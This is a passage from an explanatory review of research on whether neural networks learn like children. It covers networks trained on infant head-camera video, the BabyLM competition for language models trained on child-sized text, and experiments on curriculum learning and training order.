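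The networks trained on video in order did about as well as one trained on shuffled video. So a learner can acquire these abilities from experience in its natural order, without having all of it available at once. But the natural order gave the networks no measurable advantage, even though a baby's early months may prepare it for later ones.

The same objection applies to the word-learning experiments, whose networks went over the data up to 100 times, as no child could. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a network that learned to connect words with objects from SAYCam in a single chronological pass, so such networks can learn words without that repetition.

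Aw and colleagues also found that abilities developed at different times even when the training video was shuffled, so a learner can go through something like stages without anyone arranging its experience that way. Depth judgment reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 5% of training, physics after 9%, motion tracking after 17% and object outlining after 70%. The researchers warn that this sequence depends partly on how hard each test is.

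### Why another network failed at physics

A few months before the Stanford result, Su and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained V-JEPA, a type of network developed at Meta, on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, which consists of pairs of realistic animated videos. The two videos in a pair are nearly identical, but one shows something impossible. An object might vanish behind a screen, change into something else, jump from one place to another or pass through a solid wall.

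The test measures the network's surprise because the network can't label videos as possible or impossible. At each moment, the network predicts the next part of the video, and its surprise is the difference between that prediction and what follows. It gets a pair right if its average surprise is lower for the possible video. Spelke's experiment with babies and hidden collisions relied on the same idea.

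V-JEPA trained on SAYCam got 50% of the pairs right, the same as guessing. People get 96%. A different kind of network trained on SAYCam got 53%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional video got 54%. V-JEPA 2, a newer version trained on more than a million hours of video, got 52%. With 506 pairs, chance would often produce differences of two or three points, so these scores don't show that any of the networks is better at this task than the others.

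The Stanford network's 95% doesn't contradict this, because its test was much easier: everything that matters is in view, and the outcome follows within moments. In IntPhys2, an object may be hidden for a while, so the viewer has to remember that it exists. Aw and colleagues deliberately left such events out of their test. Their network sees only two frames at a time and has no memory for tracking a hidden object.

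V-JEPA 2 was evaluated on both tests, which helps separate the effect of the test from the effect of the learning method, though the model's size differed between the two.

| Network | Training video | Short physics test | IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford network | BabyView | 95% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 37% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2 | Very large video collections | 96% | 52% |
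| V-JEPA | SAYCam | not tested | 50% |

Trained on plenty of video, V-JEPA 2 is nearly perfect on the short test but close to chance on IntPhys2, so the choice of test matters a great deal. Trained on BabyView, it does far worse than the Stanford network on the short test, so the learning method matters too. V-JEPA 2 predicts a learned numerical summary of each hidden region, while the Stanford network predicts the pixels. The Stanford network's training also keeps information about movement in a few patches, which makes it easy to test what the network predicts would happen if something moved. V-JEPA's kind of training apparently needs much more video to produce such predictions.

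Su and colleagues found that V-JEPA's surprise rose and fell in almost the same way during the possible and impossible videos. Averaging it over a whole video may therefore hide a brief reaction to the impossible moment. The test might underestimate what the networks have learned, but a network that clearly predicted that hidden objects would reappear should have done better.

### From the nursery to adult video

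In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more general system from SAYCam that could answer questions about images in words. They based their tests on the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tasks that American researchers use to assess children up to three and a half years old. The ten tasks adapted for machines include naming pictures, counting, comparing quantities and remembering which animal appeared before.

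The team started with random weights and trained the system on clips in which speech and picture matched. CLIP and a similar network had selected these clips, so bulk training had already removed much of the confusion a child faces. The team then trained the system on more than 100,000 examples of the test tasks, after which it scored 47% at counting objects, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also matched objects by orientation almost perfectly.

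The system did much worse on picture vocabulary. Given a word and four pictures from SAYCam, it chose the right picture 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and over 90% for GPT-4o. It had evidently learned the format of certain puzzles from practice better than it had learned the meanings of words from training. It scored close to chance on two tasks it hadn't practised, although both resembled tasks it had practised.

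Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the tests with video from adults' head cameras. The system scored 41.1%, compared with 55.2% on children's video and 31.8% for guessing. Their main results list 63.9% for children's video, which would make the drop larger. Either way, the system lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on the adults' video. The adults' videos also show different homes and activities, so height and camera angle may not be the main cause.

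Another experiment bears on the argument about mismatched speech. The team replaced the caregivers' words with accurate captions written by GPT-4o and retrained the system. The overall score rose only from 63.9% to 65.4%, and picture vocabulary from 32% to 34%. The gains may have been small partly because CLIP had already discarded the worst mismatches. But the result suggests that better captions alone wouldn't make this footage good for teaching vocabulary.

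### What comes from the video and what from the design

The Stanford experiments measure the effect of design most directly, because the team changed the learning method but kept the video the same. In one variant, they hid 90% of both frames instead of only the second, and the smaller version of the network judged depth correctly 72% of the time instead of 94%. In another, they kept the original training but replaced the imagined changes with a standard method that looks for similar patches in the two pictures. Accuracy on depth fell to 87%, and the overlap on outlines fell from 50% to 42%.

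Changing the video had a moderate effect. The network trained on varied video scored between five and eleven points higher than the one trained on BabyView, depending on the task. More of the same video also helped word learning only a little. When Vong and Lake gave their network all of S's transcribed recordings, about 3.5 times as much as the original study had used, its score rose from 56.9% to 63.2%.

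A child's viewpoint seems to have no general advantage over ordinary video. The Stanford network did slightly worse when trained on a child's view, and V-JEPA failed IntPhys2 with either kind of video. Lin and colleagues' contrastive network did a little better with instructional videos than with BabyView. There are exceptions, such as V-JEPA 2, which judged depth better after training on BabyView than in its standard form. Overall, though, the results don't support the idea that babies learn efficiently because what they see is especially good to learn from.

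The Stanford team built in much less than McCarthy wanted. The network starts with random weights, without any concept of an object, and learns from video how things move. But the researchers wrote the program that pushes a patch and collects whatever moves with it, which they could write only because they already knew that the parts of an object move together. So the concept of an object comes partly from the video and partly from the researchers. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given babies similar programs, small enough to fit in the genes. They present the design partly as a reply to Sutton's argument against building human knowledge into machines.

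Nobody has found an equally effective piece of structure for learning words. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that starts with a bias towards treating a scene as a set of separate objects, an approach McCarthy might have liked. The network also allows for the chance that the thing someone names appears a little before or after the word. It scored 2.6 points higher than the 2024 network on a version of the SAYCam word test.

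Lin and colleagues suggest that learners need cues such as where the speaker is looking or pointing, and a memory of what people were just talking about. Su and colleagues think that networks may have to connect what they see with their own movements. BabyView's sensors record how the child's head moved, so a network could begin to learn this connection, but only from movements the child chose. S could look towards a noise, drop a spoon to see it fall or hold up a toy until someone named it, but a network trained on S's video can't act to get information it lacks.

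## How well does a machine learn language from as many words as a child hears?

Language models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by adolescence, learn most of the English grammar that researchers test. The best model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair 86% of the time. The models do much worse at common sense, at keeping track of where things are, and at forming some questions that children master early. Most of these experiments use only text, so they avoid the blurred pictures and mismatched speech that may have limited the networks in the head-camera studies.

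### The gap in words

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to BabyLM (2026), a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The gap has since grown. Alibaba, a Chinese company, reported training Qwen3, its 2025 family of open models, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the typical English rate of three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the 100 million a child hears by age 13. The ratio is rough because Qwen3's data also includes computer code and many languages besides English.

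The figure for children is an estimate too. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight American children at home for up to 990 days each, and software transcribed between 6 and 27 million words spoken near each child. At the highest rate, a child would reach 100 million words at about age ten. Children need fewer than that to learn grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process sentences much like adults by age five, after about 50 million words.

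### The rules of BabyLM

Since 2023, BabyLM entrants have trained models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may replace any of it with text of their own. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, give the make-up of the larger version:

| Source | Millions of words |
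|---|---|
| Conversations with young children | 28.4 |
| Children's stories | 25.5 |
| Film subtitles | 21.8 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15.3 |
| British conversations | 7.6 |
| American telephone calls | 0.2 |

Less than a third of the corpus comes from conversations with young children, and some of that is the children's own speech. Earlier versions also contained racist and sexual passages, and some models trained on them produced hate speech, so the organisers released a cleaned-up corpus for 2026.

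In the first two years, entrants could train on the same text as often as they liked. More passes gave better scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computers. The repetition was also unrealistic, because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025, the organisers have capped the total number of words a model processes, including repeats, at 100 million in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict. That usually means ten passes through the training text. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes give a model an advantage, because a child hears most things only once.

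### Mary likes her bike

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. An example is "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model doesn't have to explain anything. The test program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive words,

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

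and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Suppose the model gives "likes" a probability of 0.004 after "Mary" and gives "like" 0.0002. If it gives the remaining words equal probabilities in both sentences, the correct sentence comes out 20 times as likely. Guessing would score 50%. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the pooled judgement of several people scores 96%.

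Other tests use similar comparisons. One describes objects moving in and out of numbered boxes, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to five statements about what a box contains. Another checks whether the model attributes the properties of a category to a made-up kind of animal that belongs to it. For other tests, researchers fine-tune the model on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

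In 2025 the organisers added tests of how closely models resemble people. One compares the order in which a model and children learn words. Another checks whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gave a low probability. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2026 version of this reading test scores a model only on the variation in reading times that word length, frequency and similar factors leave unexplained, so a low score can still be meaningful. If those factors explain 20% of the variation, and adding the model's probabilities raises that to 24%, the model has explained 4 of the remaining 80 points and scores 5%.

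### What won

ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, changed the network so that each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights, so a layer can draw mostly on the outputs that help. ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 85% after 100 million.

The same two researchers won in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 86% on BLiMP, the highest of the models that Bazin and colleagues compare. Only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM corpus, and the rest was textbook-style passages written by another language model and educational web pages. About a tenth of the total was speech to children. The rules limit how many words a model gets, but they allow text written by a model that was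 itself trained in bulk.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate awards for language ability and human-likeness. Among models trained on 100 million words, the ability award went to a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with varying numbers of words missing. Among those trained on 10 million, it went to a model trained by hiding mainly the words it predicted least accurately. The human-likeness awards went to a model fine-tuned on instructions and to one built from several specialised parts.

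Charpentier and colleagues conclude that new architectures and training objectives again worked best, ahead of the more popular approach of reordering the data. This fits the Stanford results on children's video, where changing the learning method mattered more than changing the video. But progress with 100 million words had stalled. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new cap as a baseline, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, however, the best entry beat the best baseline by 58.3 to 57.3.

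Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, although they scored well below it on the fine-tuning tests. So a small model can learn the grammar in this test from a tiny fraction of the usual text. Much of that learning happens early. One family of networks scored 59% after a million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million.

### Adding pictures

A child hears words while looking at things, so the organisers tested whether pictures could make up for some of the missing text. Their corpus is half plain text and half captions for 2.9 million images. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry that used it beat the baselines. The only submission in 2025 scored 26.7 on the picture tests, where the best baseline scored 49.7. Its average on the language tests was also lower, at 49.0 against 55.8.

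With so few entries, this is weak evidence that pictures can't help. In a 2025 workshop paper outside the competition, Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a network that adjusts how much it uses the picture for each word. They also argued that the numerical summaries of the images that the organisers supplied limited what any model could learn. Captioned web images are also a poor imitation of what a child sees while someone is talking. In 2026 the organisers dropped the separate track for pictures and let entrants use pictures in the main ones.

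### The 2026 edition

The fourth edition, held in Budapest in October 2026, added a track in which a model learns from a total of 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that led this track at the time of submission. The model uses Qwen3's design but starts with random weights.

Most of its advantage came from preparing the text. Joining short snippets into passages of about 512 words raised the average score from 39.5 to 45.8, since a model can't learn much from a snippet as short as "Right." Edman and Fraser then had an existing language model remove fillers such as "uh" and "you know", shorten the passages and translate them, which raised the score to 48.5. A larger network that processes text letter by letter raised it to 50.2. So the model benefited from expert editing, which the speech a baby hears doesn't get.

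A model developed by Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University, led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September, though the leaderboard doesn't decide the awards. Yang and colleagues report that the model averaged 42.25 over nine tests, while the best entry from another team averaged 41.80. Scores on individual tests are more informative about what such models know. Among the ten leading models that Yang and colleagues list, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores on a test of everyday physical common sense ranged from 36% to 41%, and guessing would score 37.5%.

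Ten times as much text helped only somewhat. The Strict entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 59.5% on basic world knowledge, the highest of any Strict entry at the time of writing. Guessing would give 50%. The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). GPT-BERT scored higher in 2024, when entrants could still train on the same text any number of times.

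### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. BabyLM's organisers considered using such prompts in place of the compute-intensive fine-tuning tests, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from the examples.

Charpentier and colleagues point to a likely reason. This ability depends on parts of a network called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and use what came after it to predict what comes next. If a story has introduced a Captain Velk, an induction head makes "Velk" more probable after the next "Captain". The same mechanism helps a model continue a pattern set by examples. Olsson and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, found that induction heads develop only after a network has processed 2.5 to 5 billion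 tokens. BabyLM caps training at a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is roughly half the lower figure. Another design might develop induction heads sooner, and the organisers encourage entrants to look for one.

A model that can tell "likes" from "like" but can't learn a task from three written examples isn't ready for the teaching through language that Turing had in mind. The models also miss much of how people use language. Askari and colleagues (2025) tested models' grasp of conversational norms, such as staying relevant, and found that those trained on 100 million words were well behind children.

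### Do they learn as infants do?

Bazin and colleagues reviewed the BabyLM winners and related experiments to ask what high scores reveal about infants. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued long ago that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars, yet they reliably settle on the right one. If a network without such constraints learned grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would undermine his argument.

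Questions are the standard example. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first "is" would say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules give the same result for short sentences such as "the dog is hungry", which make up most of what a child hears.

GPT-2, a standard design that predicts the next word, scored 65% on pairs that test constructions like this after training on 10 million words. It barely beat guessing on the questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. In separate experiments, networks trained on conversations with children also failed to follow the correct rule. BLiMP covers more common constructions, so a model can do well on it without learning the grammar at the centre of the dispute. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these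 networks don't refute Chomsky, but that their failures don't prove him right either.

Bazin and colleagues argue that a model of infant learning should benefit from the kind of language infants hear. GPT-2 scored 61% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children, and the same after training on as many words of Wikipedia. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks and infants learn in different ways. Another comparison favoured child-like text, so the evidence is mixed.

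But a transcript leaves out the exaggerated tone adults use with babies, the pointing, and the objects in front of the child. A network that gains nothing from the words might still gain from those cues. BLiMP also uses many words that adults rarely say to toddlers, which puts a network trained on conversations with toddlers at a disadvantage.

### A thousand days of speech

Raviv and colleagues came closer to a child's situation by training a separate model on the speech around each of the eight children they had recorded. Each model started with random weights and received sound instead of text. One part learned to sort the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. When the model could reliably predict a sequence of units, the program added that sequence to a dictionary.

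The models went through the recordings day by day, in order. At the end of each simulated day, they replayed some speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up, in rough imitation of how sleep strengthens memories. They learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew at about the same pace as the children's, which parents recorded on a monthly checklist.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because three settings, including the learning rate and the amount of replay, could differ from one child's model to another's. The models' input was also a clean computer voice reading the transcripts, without household noise. And a model counted as knowing a word once it could predict the word's sounds, while the parents reported which words their child understood or said.

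In the study, published in *Science* in November 2026, models given only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026). Models without the nightly replay struggled even with plenty of speech. The SAYCam recordings captured only a small part of what S heard, so the networks trained on them may have missed much of the repetition that a child learns from.

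## Does the order of lessons matter?

Children hear "where's the ball?" years before they read an essay, while a language model may process a legal contract in its first minute of training. Starting with easier text speeds up early training, and it has kept some very small models from getting worse late in the process. But the benefit shrinks as models grow, and some of it may have little to do with the easy-to-hard order.

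### A network that had to start small

The best-known evidence for starting with easy sentences comes from *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993), which trained a small network to predict the next word in a miniature version of English. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object while others couldn't take one, and nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network received one word at a time, along with a copy of its internal state after the previous word, which served as its memory. Each word had an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked "chase" as a verb or linked "boy" to "boys".

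When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. It could make "see" agree with "boys" across a relative clause but still fail to make "chases" agree with "girl" inside the clause, even though those two words were next to each other. Elman tried other network designs and settings, and they failed in the same way.

He then divided the training into five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences that the network went through five times. The first phase had no relative clauses. The share of complex sentences then rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This time the network learned the language and handled sentences it had never seen.

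Elman didn't think children learn this way, because they hear complex sentences from the beginning. But their memory does grow, so in a second experiment he used the full language throughout and wiped the network's memory after every three or four words at first. He lengthened this window by a word in each of the next three phases and stopped wiping the memory in the fifth. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the network did about as well in the end. A learner that remembers only four words can't follow a long relative clause, so it learns short patterns first without anyone sorting its lessons. Elman concluded that the limits of childhood may help people learn language.

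### Starting with everything

Rohde and Plaut (1997) could not reproduce the benefit in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*. They trained 240 networks like Elman's on similar languages. Half trained from the start on a set in which 75% of the sentences were complex, while the other half worked up to that set through three easier ones. Both groups made 26 passes through the training data in total. The networks that started with the difficult set did better overall, and starting small did not give better results in any of the six versions of the language.

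Rohde and Plaut also made the language more realistic. In Elman's language, any noun could go with any verb of the right form. Most of theirs restricted the pairings, so that, for example, only people could walk another animal, and that animal had to be a dog. When rules like this also applied between a noun and the relative clause describing it, starting with complex sentences became a bigger advantage. Rohde and Plaut argue that the words between the noun and its verb then give clues about the noun, so the network can build up from short patterns to long ones by itself. A network that trains only on simple sentences at first may have to reorganise what it has learned when it gets complex ones.

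They did find one language in which starting small clearly helped. Unlike in natural languages, every sentence in it was complex, and the relative clause had no connection with the rest of the sentence, not even agreement in number.

To find out why Elman's network had failed, Rohde and Plaut removed every known difference between his language and theirs and adopted training settings similar to his. For instance, they set the starting weights within 0.001 of zero, rather than allowing values up to 1. Starting with complex sentences still gave a lower error than starting with simple ones (0.088 against 0.107). But the error had been only 0.004 with their own settings, so the settings mattered far more than the order. Elman's network may have needed to start with simple sentences only because its settings made learning hard.

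*Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reported that networks could learn a language without starting with simplified sentences or a limited memory. Both hindered learning more as the language became more like English. The networks were tiny and had a vocabulary of 26 words, so the results can't show what a human childhood is for, but they do remove the main experimental support for starting small.

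### Difficulty scores and pacing

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues named the general approach "curriculum learning" in 2009. A curriculum needs a difficulty score to rank the examples from easy to hard and a pacing rule to set how fast the learner moves up the ranking. In the 2009 definition, the learner keeps training on the easy examples as harder ones are added, until it is training on everything. Many later experiments instead go through the examples strictly in order of difficulty, so the learner stops training on the easy ones as it advances.

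Suppose the difficulty score is average sentence length. A researcher uses it to divide a library into three equal groups, and has a training budget of 42 million words. Three common pacing rules would spend the budget like this, in millions of words:

| Pacing rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Inverse quadratic | 27 | 12 | 3 |

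In quadratic pacing with N groups, numbered from the easiest, group i gets the share i² / (1² + 2² + … + N²). With three groups, the shares are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The inverse rule assigns the same shares in the opposite order. A learner on the quadratic rule gets more hard text than one on the linear rule and reaches it sooner, after 15 million words instead of 28 million. To test order alone, an experimenter has to give every learner exactly the same texts.

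In 2021 Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur published a large test of when curricula help, using networks that recognise images. They compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders, all with a pool of examples that grew during training. On standard image collections, the random order did at least as well as the others. Easy-first helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong, but hard-first did not. Language models are trained under similar conditions, since they usually go through an enormous amount of messy text only once.

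### An early lead that shrinks

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models to test whether the idea works for pretraining. Most had half a billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The team averaged each model's results on eight tests of common sense, language understanding, reading and knowledge.

In the cleanest experiment, every model got the same text, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures: length, variety of vocabulary, how far a compression program can shrink the text, the number of tokens per word, a readability formula, and how improbable the text is according to another language model. With five of these measures, the sorted model was ahead for about the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and most of the models finished level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead. Sorting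 by variety of vocabulary worked best. That model's highest score was 1.8% above the shuffled model's, and it got there in 18% fewer steps.

Readability was the exception. The formula gives higher scores to easier text, and Zhang and colleagues describe sorting text from low to high on each score. Unless they reversed the order for readability, the model got the hardest text first, which would explain why it began behind and caught up steadily. The model trained on text sorted by improbability started well and then declined, probably because the most improbable web text is often junk.

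An early lead might also come from better text rather than from the order. To check, the team shuffled all the text that several of the best models trained on sorted text had processed up to their peak, and trained new models on it. The new models beat those trained on an ordinary random sample but did worse than those trained on sorted text. The choice of text therefore explains part of the lead, and the order explains some of the rest.

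For anyone who wants to raise a machine in stages, the most useful result suggests that early lessons can have a small effect that outlasts them. Zhang and colleagues took a model that had trained on text sorted by vocabulary and gave it another 10 billion tokens of new, shuffled text. It did 2.6% better than a model that had trained on shuffled text throughout. The lead was 3.5% when they continued from the sorted model's best point instead of its last, but they had picked that point by its test scores, which inflates the result. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the improvement was about 3.1%. They also report benefits for models with one and three billion weights.

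One successful order differed from growing up in that the model returned to the easy material each time it finished the hardest. When difficulty was measured by the compression score, the model did especially well going from easy to hard ten times, with a billion tokens in each round. It matched the shuffled model's best result in 42% fewer steps.

### Three hundred billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, followed the effects of order for much longer. They trained models with 14 million to one billion weights on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. Every model got the same passages once. Their smallest model had more than 21,000 tokens of training text per weight, compared with 20 for Zhang and colleagues' standard model, so its size was likely to limit how much it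 could learn.

They compared shuffled text with three sorted orders. One used the average age at which people learn the words in a passage, and another used how common the words are. The third used the variety of verbs:

verb variation = number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs)

A passage with 16 verbs scores 3 if 12 of them are different, and 1 if only four are.

For the first 60 billion tokens, the order made little difference. After that, the smaller models trained on shuffled text began to deteriorate, and their loss rose after having fallen. At the same time, a few patterns came to dominate the output layer, which converts a model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. In a small model, this layer has too few dimensions for all the distinctions it needs to make. Sorting the text largely prevented these changes in models with up to 160 million weights.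 At 410 million weights, the order made hardly any difference.

Elgaar and Amiri also measured how much the weight changes computed from different batches of text disagree with one another:

noise scale = total variance of the changes / (size of the average change)²

If the variance is 8 and the average change has a size of 2, the noise scale is 2. When the noise scale is high, a single batch is a poor guide to which way the weights should move. In models of up to 70 million weights, shuffled text often produced more noise than sorted text. In larger models, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

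The team trained the largest model, with a billion weights, on text in only two orders, shuffled and sorted by verbs, because each run took about 5,700 hours on a high-end chip. The differences were smaller than in the small models, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat them as evidence of a lasting advantage at large scale.

The researchers tested whether direction matters by reversing the verb order for a model with 31 million weights. This model was less accurate than the one trained in the original order for most of the run, and it lost much of the late advantage. So direction mattered, at least for this score and this model size. But the reversed order still produced a better output layer than shuffling did, so sorting may help a little even in reverse.

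On tests of grammar, the effect depended on the construction. One set of sentence pairs checks whether a model prefers "Tom saw the cake that Anna ate" to something like "Tom saw what Anna ate the cake". These are the percentages correct at three of the sizes:

| Weights | Sorted by verb variety | Sorted by age of learning | Sorted by word frequency | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 53.1 | 42.9 | 42.4 |
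| 70 million | 77.5 | 70.1 | 61.6 | 63.9 |
| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 83.7 |

The verb order gave the small models a clear lead, but not the larger one. On phrases such as "at least" and "more than", however, models trained on shuffled text did better. Averaged over five sizes up to 410 million weights, they answered 76% correctly, compared with 62% to 67% for models trained on the sorted orders. Elgaar and Amiri singled out these constructions and a few others because the orders differed on them, and the scores vary a lot between model sizes, so some of the differences are probably noise. With the age order, for instance, the smallest model scored 26% on those phrases and the next smallest scored 75%.

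Finally, the team looked for stages of development. They took 14 measurements of each model's weights throughout training and used a statistical method to assign every point in the run to one of five phases. The smallest models went through the same phases in the same sequence under all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each. Similarly, Aw and colleagues found that abilities emerged one after another even when the video was shuffled.

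### When the easiest text is computer code

Ordering the lessons by the age at which people learn words was less like a childhood than it sounds, because the scoring software gave a zero to any word missing from its dictionaries. This put computer code and tables of numbers at the "early" end, next to dialogue and simple instructions.

The frequency order ran from rare words to common ones, the reverse of what a child hears. It put a lot of code and programming questions first, more medical abstracts in the middle, and more general web pages at the end. Elgaar and Amiri chose this direction because trained models made smaller errors on passages with rarer words. Code is repetitive, so a model can predict it easily even though a toddler can't understand it. The hardest end of the scale was also odd, containing one letter repeated over and over, strings of insurance keywords, and lists of Spanish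 verbs with their translations.

Sorting by difficulty also changed which kinds of text came first. A model that trains on web pages last may do better on some tests because its most recent training was on ordinary prose. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the source. That would require sorting the passages within each source and keeping the mix of sources constant throughout training. The same doubt applies to any study that sorts a varied collection of text, including the one by Zhang and colleagues.

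### Reordering ten million words

The BabyLM corpus seems better suited to a child-like order, since it ranges from conversations with toddlers to Wikipedia. Entrants have sorted it by sentence length, complexity, vocabulary and source. But Charpentier and colleagues found that in 2025 reordering was again less effective than its popularity would suggest. One winner that year trained mainly on the words it predicted worst, rather than starting with easy material.

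GPT-BERT, the strong baseline in that competition, was trained in a way that partly resembled Elman's second experiment. It trained on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of the run, 256 for the next fifth and 512 for the last, so the stretch of text it could use grew over time. But short passages also take less compute to process, and the organisers didn't report a version that used long passages throughout, so we can't tell from the scores whether the gradual increase helped.

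Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that the problem was relying on human ideas of difficulty. They replaced these with a measure taken from a model's own training. They trained a model on shuffled text and saved a copy after each of ten passes. For each document, they calculated how training on it would change each copy's weights, and compared that change with the changes other documents would cause. Changes in the same direction score 1, and unrelated changes score 0. If a document's similarities to three others are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, its average influence is 0.6. More typical documents score higher. Finally, they trained a new model on the documents in an order based on these scores.

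The team trained 84 models using two network designs, three versions of the corpus and 14 orders. Sorting by influence often helped. The best model averaged 59.2% over the tests, against 51.2% for the same design trained on the same text in random order. The other design gained at most 4.6 points. The biggest gain was 12.4 points, from a weak baseline of 46.6%. But it came from dropping the least influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffling the rest, which selects lessons rather than ordering them.

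Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order did consistently better, so the gains probably didn't come from progressing from easy to hard. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from grouping instead, because sorting in either direction puts similar documents into the same batch. The more child-like schedules, in which the material grew harder from pass to pass and didn't return to earlier documents, did worse overall than schedules that covered the whole corpus in every pass. The exception was a hand-made order that began with speech to children, which gained 11.8 points for one network design on the standard corpus. One such result doesn't make the order a reliable method, but it shows how much the effect of ordering can depend on the network.

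### Saving the best text for last

Developers of large models rarely sort text by difficulty, but they no longer shuffle all of it into a single phase. Elgaar and Amiri point to three examples. Meta changed the mix of sources while pretraining Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, split the pretraining of OLMo 2 into a long first stage and a shorter "mid-training" stage with a larger share of high-quality text. For Olmo 3, it added a stage that trains the model to handle long documents.

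The usual reason for saving the best text until late in training is that the most recent text strongly influences a network. Shuffling keeps any one subject from benefiting from this during the main stage, and developers then use the effect in mid-training. High-quality text is also scarce, so they want to use it where it has the most effect. The benefit may also depend on the model's size. When Meta tried ending training with practice problems from two mathematics tests, its Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights improved a great deal, while the one with 405 billion hardly improved.

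This is a little like schooling, in that broad education comes before specialised training and short texts come before long ones. Unlike primary school, though, the first stage mixes research papers with children's stories from the start. Schools teach easy things first because later lessons build on them, whereas mid-training puts high-quality text last, whether it is easy or hard. These developers also largely plan the stages in advance, and a model moves to the next stage once it has trained on a set number of tokens. An automatic curriculum would instead respond to what the learner can do. Most training in how to behave comes later still, in post-training.

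We also can't conclude from the success of mid-training that order matters, because adding a larger share of good text changes which text the model learns from as well as when it sees it. A fair test would be to train a second model on exactly the same tokens, with the high-quality text spread evenly over the whole run. There is also little theory about when to change the mix. Elgaar and Amiri cite two recent methods for choosing a mix, Data Mixing Laws and Olmix, and both leave changing it mid-run to future work.

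## Does a responsive teacher do better than a fixed body of text?

When a child makes a mistake, a parent notices and changes what they say next, but a model that learns from fixed text gets the same next sentence whether or not it understood the last one. Experiments on kittens and infants suggest that learners benefit when they can act on the world and when someone responds to them. However, small language models that practised with a teacher have improved mainly at what the teacher rewarded, and the best models trained only on text still score higher.

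### Kittens and infants

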